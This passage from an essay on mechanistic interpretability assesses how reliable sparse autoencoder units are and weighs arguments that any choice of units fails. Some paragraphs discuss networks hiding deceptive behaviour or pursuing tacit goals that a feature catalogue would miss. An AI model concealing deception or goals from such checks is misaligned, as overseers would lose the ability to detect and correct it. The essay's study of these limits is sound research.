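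d = 0.985w + 0.174v

When only one feature is active, at strength 1, the reading along d is 0.985 for the first feature and 0.174 for the second. The unit's strong activations would then be correct, while many of its weak ones would come from an unrelated feature. This error is fairly easy to remove. Templeton and colleagues report that rounding weak activations down to zero can make units more specific without adding much reconstruction error. But if the network uses low values to represent uncertainty, rounding also discards that information.

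The main argument for tolerating weak activations is that they have little effect on the output. In a one-layer network, this is nearly a mathematical fact, because a unit's effect on the next-token scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for deeper networks. Later layers could in principle respond sharply to a small change.

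Tests of interpretability have tended to focus on strong activations too. One metric, described in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, gives more weight to examples that activate the unit more strongly. Klindt and colleagues varied how extreme the test images were for their image classifier and found that both neurons and learned directions became less predictable as the images became less extreme. The learned directions remained more predictable than the neurons, but ratings based only on top images would make both kinds of unit look more interpretable than they are.

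### When a unit stays silent

The discussion so far has been about specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the unit fires. A unit can also fail to fire when the concept is present. Its sensitivity is the share of inputs containing the concept on which it fires.

The earlier definition of approximate monosemanticity, in which errors above ε occur on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs, barely constrains sensitivity when a concept is rare. Suppose a unit for Arabic misses one Arabic token in seven, which is only about two of every ten thousand tokens overall. A unit that never fired would be wrong on thirteen in ten thousand, so it would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.002 despite being useless. For rare concepts, we therefore need to measure sensitivity separately, using only inputs that contain the concept.

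The Arabic unit has gaps of this kind. In a sample of text, it did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic unit fired on exactly those tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar case. One unit in its dictionary fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, and two other units fire on the apostrophes in words such as "we'll" and "don't". In these cases, the units together represent the concept much better than any one of them.

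Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of thousands of units in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each unit, they collected 15 text extracts that activate it and had another language model write ten similar texts. Sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate the unit. They did not give the model that wrote the texts a description of the unit, so a poor description could not lower the score.

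Most units did well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Among 1,347 units with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the matching texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Tian and colleagues then checked whether the new texts really matched. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 per cent of the real examples, so bad test texts explain few of the failures.

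Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In dictionaries of about 65,000 units, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94, meaning that the average unit missed about one matching text in fourteen. In dictionaries of about a million units, the average was between 0.85 and 0.87, or about one miss in seven. The same trend appeared in seven sparse autoencoder designs on two models. One known cause is absorption, in which a general unit does not activate because a more specific one has.

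These averages probably make the larger dictionaries look better than they are. Tian and colleagues had to leave out units that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and units that often stopped firing when an extract was shortened. This removed 51 per cent of the units sampled from the smaller dictionaries and 79 per cent of those from the larger ones. The results don't show how sensitive the excluded units are.

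### What happens when researchers change a unit

To find out whether the network uses the Arabic unit, Bricken and colleagues set it to zero and ran the rest of the network. The network got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, whether the unit had been strongly or moderately active. When they held the unit at its maximum, the network produced Arabic text. The sparse autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effects on later layers, so these tests are independent evidence that the unit does what its label suggests.

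Changing units in Claude 3 Sonnet had more striking effects. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge unit at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another unit fires on errors in computer code. It responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a misspelling in an English sentence. With this unit at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. With the unit set to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have given without the bug. A third unit fires on functions that add numbers. With this unit at five times its maximum, the model predicted that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3, and described the function as adding.

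A badly labelled direction probably wouldn't produce such specific mistakes. But activations several times the normal maximum never occur on ordinary inputs, so these experiments are limited evidence about what the unit does at normal strength. Setting a unit to zero is a better test of that. Templeton and colleagues did this with the unfinished text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, where the model had to choose between "sad" and "happy". The two units with the largest effect in favour of "sad" respond to people wanting to be alone and to expressions of sadness.

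This example also shows why strength of activation is an imperfect guide to importance. Excluding units that respond to the start of any text, the unit for wanting to be alone was the most active on average. The next two respond to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone", and the researchers learned less from them about how the model reached its answer than from the sadness unit. Even if a unit's strongest activations matter more than its weak ones, a weakly active unit can matter more than a strongly active one with a different meaning.

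### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even if every unit had a perfect label, the labels would only explain the rebuilt activation ĥ. The true activation also contains the error term:

h = ĥ + e

No unit describes e, but later layers receive it as part of their input, and it could be much too large to ignore. For Claude 3 Sonnet, all three dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance (the average squared distance of the activations from their mean), leaving up to 35 per cent in e. Taking the square root to convert squared distances to lengths, the typical length of e could be as much as √0.35 ≈ 0.59 times the typical distance of an activation from the mean.

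Variance doesn't tell us how much the network relies on the missing part. A more direct test is to replace the layer's true activations with the reconstruction and see how much the network's predictions suffer. Bricken and colleagues compared this with deleting the layer's activations altogether:

share recovered = (loss without layer − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss without layer − normal loss)

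Suppose a network has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 4.0 without the layer. If the reconstruction gives a loss of 3.21, it has recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. Bricken and colleagues reached this figure with a dictionary of 4,096 directions, but they warn against reading it as "79 per cent understood", because some of the units are not fully monosemantic and the remaining loss may depend on a very large number of rare features.

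Larger dictionaries shrink the remainder. The largest in the 2023 study, with 131,072 directions, was 32 times the size of the main dictionary and reduced the unrecovered share from 21 to 5.5 per cent. A weaker sparsity penalty also reduces the remainder, but it leaves more active units to interpret on each input. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, fell roughly as a power law as they increased computing power. Each doubling of computing power therefore lowered the loss by about the same percentage, so each successive doubling brought a smaller absolute improvement.

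Adding directions to a dictionary doesn't always add working units. In the 34-million dictionary, about 65 per cent of the units never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60 per cent of them.

Whether a concept gets its own unit depends largely on how common it is. In a dictionary with N working units, a concept had about an even chance of getting one if it appeared slightly less than once in every N tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion working units. The reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no unit of its own, because several units can describe it together. New York City, for instance, could be represented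 by "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", but an analyst searching for a unit labelled "New York City" wouldn't find one.

The case for ever larger dictionaries has become less straightforward since 2024. Tian and colleagues cite SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, as evidence that wider sparse autoencoders improve both reconstruction and the interpretability of units, but their own measurements show that sensitivity declines as width increases. Anthropic had described dictionary size as a "knob" that sets how finely we see the model. If size changed only that, finer units should be just as reliable on their own narrower concepts. The sensitivity test used texts modelled on each unit's own examples, so it shouldn't penalise a unit merely for being narrow. The decline suggests that larger dictionaries gain some of their coverage by giving up reliability.

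On this evidence, a dictionary unit's label is probably right when the unit fires strongly on text similar to the text used to build the dictionary, and it is far more likely to be right than a neuron's label. The concept may still be present when the unit doesn't fire, and part of the layer's activity has no label at all. The restriction to similar text matters because Templeton and colleagues drew the activations for their specificity test from the dictionary's own training data. Some units may work more widely. The Golden Gate Bridge unit also fires on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions of it in Chinese, Russian and Greek, even though the dictionary's training data contained no images. But this unit was hand-picked, and finding out how many others are like it would require tests on data chosen to differ from the training text.

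## The case that every choice of units fails somewhere

Sceptics think every dictionary will leave some gaps in coverage and sensitivity, while researchers who favour dictionaries expect better ones to close them. The sceptics give three reasons: a network may hold knowledge that no unit encodes, short descriptions leave out rare cases, and units learned from activations may describe the data instead of the network. None of these arguments proves that every choice of units fails somewhere, and some support more of that claim than others.

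### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong version, that networks represent all or nearly all of their features as directions. Finding millions of interpretable directions is little evidence for the strong version, because a method that searches for directions can find only directions.

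Explaining a whole network with a catalogue of features also requires assuming that people can understand each direction in isolation. The strong feature hypothesis combines both assumptions, but the second can fail even if the first holds. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has one exact role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network kept a similar counter as a direction, someone who studied only the texts that activate it would probably never guess what it was for.

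A unit's role may also change with context. Smith used SAEs to study how small language models handle relative clauses and found units that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. On the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, many of these units seemed to do something more specific. A label based on those examples would be wrong for relative clauses. This is direct evidence that a unit's label can fail on ordinary text, but Smith mentions it only in passing and gives no figures.

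### Knowledge that no unit encodes

The essay's more fundamental objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for it, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it held a belief that no part of it encodes.

Suppose a chess player stores the rule for how a knight moves and looks it up when needed. Something has to apply the rule, and if applying it always required another stored rule, the player would need infinitely many. So at some point the player must act correctly without a further rule. Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, some variable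 presumably records the choice, but perhaps nothing short of the entire system represents the reason for it.

Goals can be tacit too. Many animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal anywhere. Listing all of a network's features and checking whether any is dangerous may therefore fail to make AI safe, because a complete list could omit a goal that the network pursues tacitly. The possibility of tacit knowledge also weakens a common argument for larger dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs that had no units in the dictionary. This shows that there are more features to find only if the network needs a direction for every fact it can recall.

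Dennett's argument shows that some tacit knowledge is unavoidable, so a catalogue of features can't by itself explain everything a network does. But it doesn't show that any unit has the wrong label. Every unit could match its stated meaning on every input, with err(x) = 0, while the missing knowledge lay in how one layer's units produce the next layer's. The argument therefore doesn't support any of the formal versions of the impossibility claim. It also doesn't show which knowledge is tacit. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and uses the example only to show that tacit computation is possible. The argument therefore doesn't rule out dangerous tacit goals, but it gives no reason to think them likely.

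Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If they are right, researchers may still be able to understand tacit knowledge, since an explanation can describe a procedure as well as list features.

One reader of the essay replied that current methods can't show whether some features aren't directions, or whether all features are directions but people can't understand some of them. Smith answered that a mechanism that has a clear function but doesn't break down into directions would be strong evidence for the first possibility. Smith later wrote that the essay should have called the strong hypothesis wrong outright, at least if it assumes that every direction has a human meaning. Saying that a network recognises a concept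 by activating a unit for it doesn't explain how the unit recognises the concept.

### What short descriptions leave out

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object on grounds of size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a person can work with only about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If it captured the model's behaviour, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller.

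They accept that an analyst can compress a model a lot by identifying its core features. But this loses the many unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity handles these cases, and the risks often arise in them. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, an explanation could be wrong about every dangerous request and still be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

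Dictionaries are especially likely to miss rare concepts, because SAE training minimises an average over many activations, so a concept counts in proportion to how often it appears. Adding a unit for a concept found in one token in a thousand reduces the average error about 10,000 times as much as adding one for an equally strong concept found in one token in ten million. This would explain why common concepts were more likely to get their own units in Claude 3 Sonnet.

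The demand that the description fit in a paragraph is less convincing, because nobody expects a dictionary to be that short. If each label in the dictionary of 34 million directions were 100 characters long, the labels would fill 3.4 gigabytes. People could look up the entries they needed, as they do in an encyclopaedia. But each label is short, so the same problem arises on a smaller scale. For example, the label "Arabic script" leaves out exceptions such as the prefix "al-".

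Theorems give the compression argument only limited support. Suzuki and Wang note that a complete copy of a model's weights is a faithful but unusable explanation. Even a model with a billion weights, small by current standards, takes up 16 billion bits, which would take about four years to read day and night. But their inequality doesn't show that every faithful explanation must be nearly that long. An output's complexity can't be much greater than its length, since a program can always print the output directly. For a model that answers in a paragraph, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than a paragraph. The bound can be higher if the explanation must also cover the model's internal activity, but such complexities are practically impossible to compute.

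*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, which replies to an earlier critique of the field, concedes that a full catalogue is probably impractical. It argues that analysts may not need one, because only a handful of relevant behaviours may be active on each token. Checking those for deception could take little work even if the full catalogue was enormous. Rao partly supports this with a proof that explaining a model's behaviour in one region can be much simpler than explaining the whole model. But an analyst can check for a form of deception only if the catalogue includes it, and a rare form might not have a unit.

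The same essay accepts that a network could in principle hide deceptive behaviour so well that no feasible method would find it, much as encryption hides a message, but training may not produce such networks. Similarly, no method can prove useful facts about every possible program, but engineers have formally verified important software that people wrote. The essay presents these replies as plausible stories and doesn't rate any of them as more than 50 per cent likely, so they answer the claim that interpretability can't work but don't show that it will.

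*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to the claim that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, but biologists often settle for generalisations with exceptions, as we would expect if the compression argument is right.

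Readers of Hendrycks and Hiscott also questioned the choice of units. One described a small language model given extra training on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 units specific to that training, 13 had almost no effect on predictions when removed. When the reader grouped units that tended to fire together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single unit. Another reader argued that a concept may have a stable direction only in some contexts and lose it in ambiguous ones, where interpretation is most needed. The first reader's results suggest that larger units might work better, but they could still fail in unusual cases if the second reader is right.

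The compression argument makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that any catalogue short enough to use will fail on some inputs by enough to matter. The theorems about short explanations guarantee only that the error isn't zero. The argument supports the worst-case version of the impossibility claim, but not the claim that units fail on typical inputs, because rare cases hardly affect δ.

### Units that describe the data

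Because the usual SAE learns from activations alone, without regard to what later layers do with them, its units may reflect patterns in the data that the network ignores. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and processes them independently, but every pair in its data happens to lie on a spiral. The activations may trace out a spiral too, and an SAE might assign a unit to each short stretch of it. These units would have accurate descriptions, but none would correspond to anything the network computes. (Leftovers from the way a layer approximates a function can mislead an SAE similarly.)

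A more detailed example is a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty draw a picture from those numbers. The second half applies the same geometry to every animal, with no special procedure for giraffes, so the natural units are the fifty attributes.

Now train an SAE on the activations halfway through, using data with 1,000 kinds of animal. Suppose the attributes have perpendicular directions of length one, and each of a giraffe's attributes has a strength of 1 or −1, depending on whether it is above or below average. A dictionary of attributes can rebuild the giraffe's activation exactly, but it needs all fifty directions, so the sparsity penalty is

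λ(1 + 1 + … + 1) = 50λ

A dictionary with one direction for each animal can also rebuild the activation exactly, using only the giraffe direction. The activation has length √50, so the penalty is

λ√50 ≈ 7.1λ

Training therefore favours the animal dictionary if it has enough units for all the animals and the encoder can tell them apart. An even larger dictionary might have a separate unit for fat giraffes. Smith describes a smaller case where a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six units would be enough, but an SAE with spare units might learn nine, one for each combination.

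The giraffe unit would pass most tests of interpretability. It fires only on giraffes and has a one-word label. Adding its direction to an empty activation makes the network draw a giraffe, because the direction sets all fifty attributes to the right values. Steering experiments like those on the Golden Gate Bridge unit therefore can't rule out this kind of mistake.

The mistake shows up on unfamiliar animals. If a researcher set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. The animal dictionary has no unicorn unit, so it might describe the same activation as part horse and part rhinoceros. Even on giraffes, the giraffe unit does not meet the definition in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, because "giraffe" is not a variable in the part of the computation that draws the picture.

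But the drawing network's fifty attributes keep their meaning on every input, including unicorns, so the network is a counterexample to the claim that every choice of units fails somewhere. The failure comes from the method of finding units, as in the theorems about feature attribution and feature visualization.

It is also unclear how closely language models resemble the drawing network. In an online discussion, one reader pointed out that a language model has many tasks but performs only about one at a time, and a dictionary has to cover them all. If there are 1,000 tasks, each with 50 attributes and 1,000 types of thing, the attributes would need 50,000 directions and the types would need a million. A dictionary of 65,000 directions would have room only for the attributes. By the same reasoning, however, a dictionary of several million would have room for the types, so larger dictionaries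 might describe the computation less well.

Experiments on random networks test whether patterns in the data are enough to produce interpretable units. In the shuffled network that Bricken and colleagues studied, the clearest units responded to single tokens. Other researchers found the same in a randomised version of Pythia-70m, a small language model. They then randomised everything except the first step, which turns each token into a vector. Some units fired on groups of related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making", even though the later layers had learned nothing. Units that look meaningful can therefore reflect patterns that a layer merely passes on. The units in the trained network looked much better, but this doesn't show that later layers use them one at a time.

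Others doubted that the mismatch matters, arguing that it is useful to know that a network represents red squares even if it handles "red" and "square" separately. Proponents of the argument answered that the same reasoning would also justify using neurons, since neurons describe a layer's activity without error and every direction is a combination of them. The purpose of looking for better units than neurons was to make the computation simpler to follow.

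Researchers can give the method more information, for example by training a dictionary on several layers at once, but this may not be enough. If a layer only rotates a spiral, its output is another spiral, which the dictionary would still divide into stretches. These failures are likely when an SAE learns from one layer's activations alone, but a better method might avoid them.

A variation on the animal example is harder to resolve by changing the units. Suppose some later parts of the network read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read "furry" to predict whether someone with allergies will have problems. Both directions lie in the same fifty dimensions. If the units are animals, a part that reads "furry" connects to as many as 1,000 of them. Using attributes as units fixes this, but then a part that reads "elephant" connects to fifty units.

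Including both sets in one dictionary doesn't help. The elephant direction accounts for the whole activation h, and so do the fifty attributes together. Adding both at full strength therefore gives 2h instead of h. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then each unit has half the value that the network uses. For this network, no dictionary can rebuild the activation as a sum and also give every unit its correct strength.

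One critic replied that an elephant made entirely of attributes isn't a separate concept in the network, so the attributes are the real units. But that choice connects the elephant facts to fifty attributes, even though the network retrieves them by reading a single direction. The failure is unavoidable in this example and occurs on ordinary inputs, but nobody has shown that real language models work this way. The failure also depends on requiring the units to add up to the activation. An analyst who drops that requirement can measure all fifty attributes exactly and, as long as only one animal is present, identify which of the 1,000 it is.

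## The case that the right units depend on purpose and scale

An analyst who measures both the fifty attributes and the thousand animals has two sets of units for the same layer. Some philosophers and physicists think the question of which set is the real one has no answer. In their view, a breakdown regime is where a description stops being useful, and an analyst who reaches it should switch to different units.

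### Against one true decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts, whatever anyone wants to explain. They see this assumption in researchers' frequent talk of finding a network's "true" features or carving it at its joints. Biologists don't need it. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a single event, while someone studying how the neuron fires can explain it by ion channels opening and closing. Both are describing mechanisms, and the smaller mechanism isn't more real than the larger one.

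The same reasoning applies to feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one unit with several narrower ones. Splitting is a problem for the idea that there is a single correct dictionary. Williams and colleagues would judge each dictionary by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best dictionary for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. Some research teams already work this way. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from trying to reverse engineer whole models to using methods that they can test on specific safety problems.

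This is a good reply to the complaint that dictionaries of different sizes disagree, but it doesn't apply to every failure. The Arabic unit that misses the prefix "al-" is wrong for anyone who wants to detect Arabic, at any level of detail. A purpose can also make a failure more serious. A unit that fails only on rare dangerous requests is useless for catching them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that each network contains a unique "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structure. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the network's on a chosen set of data. But different sets of units can be equally faithful. In the animal-drawing network, the attributes and the animals both reproduce the activations exactly on familiar animals, so they differ in faithfulness only if the data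 include something like a unicorn.

If usefulness is the standard, analysts still need a way to tell when they have chosen poor units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis and tests it against larger and smaller units. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, the analyst checks whether the rest of the layer carries it too. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still read information about a task from the remaining neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. If a pattern across many neurons seems to explain a behaviour, the analyst checks whether a few of them would be enough.

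Hu and colleagues then look for what stays the same when conditions change. Language models of different sizes can use much the same algorithm for a task even though different components carry it out. Similarly, individual SAE units can differ between training runs. The role a component plays may therefore be a better unit than the component itself.

Hu and colleagues also warn that results depend on how researchers measure. When researchers remove an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens), later parts of the network partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A head could therefore seem to lose its role on some inputs only because the network compensates more on them. The procedure Hu and colleagues propose would let evidence overturn a choice of units, but they report no new experiment.

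### A theory that states its own limits

Physicists routinely use descriptions that work only under certain conditions. Engineers describe a gas by its density, velocity, temperature and pressure, which are averages over enormous numbers of molecules. The fluid equations relate these averages to one another without tracking any molecule. They work as long as molecules collide often enough to share their energy and momentum with their neighbours. The test is the Knudsen number:

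Kn = average distance a molecule travels between collisions ÷ size of the system

In ordinary air, molecules travel about 70 nanometres between collisions, so in a pipe one centimetre wide the Knudsen number (Kn), the ratio of that distance to the pipe's width, is about 0.000007. At one ten-thousandth of normal pressure, molecules travel 10,000 times as far and Kn rises to 0.07. The fluid equations are usually reliable below about 0.01, so they describe air in this pipe well at normal pressure but poorly at the lower pressure.

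This limit comes from the theory itself. As Lockerby, Reese and Struchtrup, in *Switching Criteria for Hybrid Rarefied Gas Flow Solvers*, explain, physicists start from a more detailed equation for the molecules' velocities and write its solution as a series:

f = f₀ + Kn f₁ + Kn² f₂ + …

The first two terms give the fluid equations. The third term is smaller than the second by a factor of roughly Kn, which gives an estimate of the error from leaving it out. In a channel with Kn = 0.01, Lockerby and colleagues calculate that the fluid equations hold in the middle but not close to the walls. For flows like this, hybrid computer programs use the fluid equations where they hold and a slower molecular calculation elsewhere.

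An SAE label such as "Arabic script" has no equivalent of the Knudsen number, which an analyst can calculate to find out whether a description still applies. Until such a measure exists for the label, saying that the cases where it fails are outside its useful range only restates that it fails there.

### Relevant and irrelevant detail

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to develop a theory of neural networks with stated limits. They take their method from renormalisation, which physicists use to work out which small-scale details matter at larger scales.

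In a standard example, physicists model a magnet as a grid of atoms, each pointing up or down and influencing its neighbours. They replace each block of four atoms with one arrow that summarises them, which is called coarse-graining. Then they rescale the new grid to look like the old one and calculate how strongly neighbouring blocks influence each other. Repeating these steps changes the numbers that describe the magnet. A number that doubles each time grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, and one that halves shrinks to about a thousandth. Physicists call the growing numbers relevant and the shrinking ones irrelevant, because the shrinking ones have almost no effect on the magnet as a whole.

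In a network, an analyst could coarse-grain tokens, weights or activations. For example, a small dictionary may have one unit for scientists that a larger one splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The analyst chooses the dictionary's size, but Greenspan and colleagues think a good set of units shouldn't be finer than the finest structure the network has learned. By this standard, the unit for fat giraffes is a mistake if the network only uses fatness and the other attributes separately.

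Whether a feature is relevant also depends on what the analyst wants to predict. A feature that tracks commas could affect the model's grammar but not whether it refuses a request.

The main goal is a property called separation of scales. Divide an activation h into a part c that the explanation keeps and a part r that it discards, and let X be a behaviour of interest, such as the probability that the model refuses. Separation of scales then requires that

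|X(c + r) − X(c)| ≤ ε for every r that could occur

This would answer much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's compression argument, because an analyst could discard rare details knowing that they can't change X by more than ε. However, the bound doesn't guarantee that the labels on c are right, and a layer could satisfy it even if half the units in c were mislabeled.

Greenspan and colleagues think a weaker version that holds with high probability is more achievable than a strict bound. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a summary of an April 2026 workshop, also gives high-confidence statistical guarantees as the aim. Such a guarantee would allow rare exceptions, so it wouldn't refute the worst-case impossibility claim.

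Even in physics, small quantities can't always be ignored, because a "dangerously irrelevant" one shrinks with each step of coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. Something similar could happen in neural networks, since a less active unit can matter more than a more active one, as the sadness unit did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

All of this is still a research plan. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks meet the strict conditions for renormalisation. They propose a toy model and a general-purpose tool but leave both to future work, and they accept that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in real ones.

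### Does switching units answer the impossibility claim?

Whether switching helps depends on why the units fail. Suppose a layer has two neurons, p and t. The second is 0 when the text is a recipe and 1 when it is a contract. The first, which ranges from 0 to 1, gives the spiciness of a recipe or the urgency of a contract. The label "spiciness" is therefore wrong for p on contracts. No linear readout fixes this, since any weighted sum of p and t, even with a constant added, misreads spiciness by at least ¼ on some text. But an analyst who checks t first can read both concepts perfectly. The check can even be part of the units:

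spiciness = ReLU(p − t)

urgency = ReLU(p + t − 1)

On a recipe, these formulas give p and 0, and on a contract they give 0 and p. Switching therefore produces two ordinary units that keep their meaning on every input. For this layer, the impossibility claim holds for linear readouts of these concepts at any tolerance below ¼, but not for units with a ReLU, which many SAEs use.

Switching units can't help when two inputs produce the same activation h. For example, three equally active features 120 degrees apart cancel out, which gives the same activation as when none of them is active. Any rule for choosing units based only on h gives the same units for both inputs. To tell the inputs apart, the analyst would need other information, such as the original text or activations from another layer.

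With enough regimes, anyone could explain any network by describing each tiny region of its inputs separately, as in Rao's list of cubes. Switching units between regimes therefore answers the impossibility claim only if there are few enough regimes for people to understand and each has units that are interpretable within it.

When the fluid equations for a gas fail, engineers fall back on a molecular theory that they understand and that covers both regimes. Networks have no comparable theory, so the fallback is to run the network and record every activation. This predicts the output perfectly but explains nothing, so an analyst who has to resort to it has conceded that interpretation fails for that input.

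### Who detects the switch?

Nothing in a network marks where a label stops working, so the analyst has to check. This is harder than it looks even for gases, which have the Knudsen number as a guide. Many hybrid programs estimate that number locally from how sharply density, temperature or pressure varies in space. In slow flows through microscopic channels these changes are tiny, so the estimate is close to zero everywhere, even where the fluid equations are badly wrong.

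Lockerby and colleagues propose comparing the stress and heat flow that the fluid equations predict with estimates of the true values. Calculating the true values themselves would remove the reason for using the faster fluid equations, so the estimates come from a third set of equations, which is more accurate than the fluid equations and takes less computation than following the molecules.

Reconstruction error is the closest thing an SAE has to a built-in check on its units. A large error suggests that the dictionary doesn't fit the input, but a small error is only weak evidence that it does. For example, when three features are present but cancel to give h = 0, the SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly with every unit off, missing all three. Reconstruction error also doesn't test whether the units' labels are correct. To test a label, someone has to judge independently whether the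 concept is present, which is feasible for Arabic script but much harder for a concept that can't be seen in the text.

### What researchers can bound today

For very small networks, researchers can already calculate how much harm the discarded detail could do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to attend most to the largest number and copy it. Gross and colleagues ran all 17 million possible inputs and found that the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

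They then used their explanation of how the networks work to try to prove high accuracy with far less computation. Where the explanation left something out, they had to assume that the missing part reduced accuracy as much as possible. One proof needed about four million times less computation than checking every input and guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy. Another needed about 16 times less computation than that, but guaranteed only 70 per cent.

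This network should have been an easy case for separating scales. The main pattern in how it directs attention was about 620 times as strong as the next, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on word order left accuracy at 99.9 per cent. Discarding these details did little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the resulting errors all pushing the output in the same direction. For example, a hundred errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. Further layers can multiply these errors. If each of 30 layers could at most double an error, the worst case would be about a billion times the original.

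Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtain guarantees closer to what Greenspan and colleagues want. They study circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that researchers think produce a behaviour. They use verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the whole network's output for every image in a small region around each test image. They can also prove that the outputs stay close on the test images when the parts left out of the circuit take any values that a chosen range of inputs could produce. Circuits they found by sampling, without such proofs, could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

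These are real bounds on discarded detail, but they cover standard vision models from verification research, and only the regions the researchers choose. They also concern the network's output, so a circuit could satisfy them while its neurons remained polysemantic. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit a method finds won't change after a limited number of edits to the dataset.

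*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports early results on coarse-graining itself. It merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks and measures how two numbers describing their interactions change. Near the point where the network suddenly begins to generalise, both numbers grow under merging, which makes them "relevant" in the renormalisation sense. This is a genuine renormalisation step, but it concerns the network's overall behaviour and doesn't assign a meaning to any unit.

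Greenspan's organisation, Principles of Intelligence, has since set up a research division called PIRAMID to pursue the programme. In *Introducing PIRAMID*, from July 2026, the organisation declines to name neurons, SAE features or circuits as the fundamental unit. In a progress report the same month, PIRAMID described a method that looks for features in how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. In networks trained on a form of clock arithmetic, the method recovered the wave-like features the networks were known to use. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the directions it found matched known grammatical features better than those found by a standard method.

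The division has also built artificial datasets with a known hierarchy of coarse and fine concepts, so that researchers can check whether a method finds the right units at each level. So far it has trained networks on this data and found that linear readouts recover the concepts better from the networks' activations than from the raw input. It plans to compare the known concepts with the units SAEs find, and to create a public benchmark.

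## How many features can be active before readings fail

An analyst has to read all the units, coarse or fine, from the same d numbers. With three features in a plane, readings start to fail as soon as two are active together. A layer of a large language model has thousands of dimensions, so more features can be active at once, but there is still a limit. Mathematicians can estimate this limit without knowing what any feature means, provided that features are directions that add up.

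### The overlap that no arrangement can avoid

Suppose a layer with d dimensions stores m features, and feature i has strength fᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length one. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + the sum of fⱼ × (wᵢ · wⱼ) over every other feature j

The terms after fᵢ are interference. The Welch bound (1974) sets a minimum for the average size of the overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

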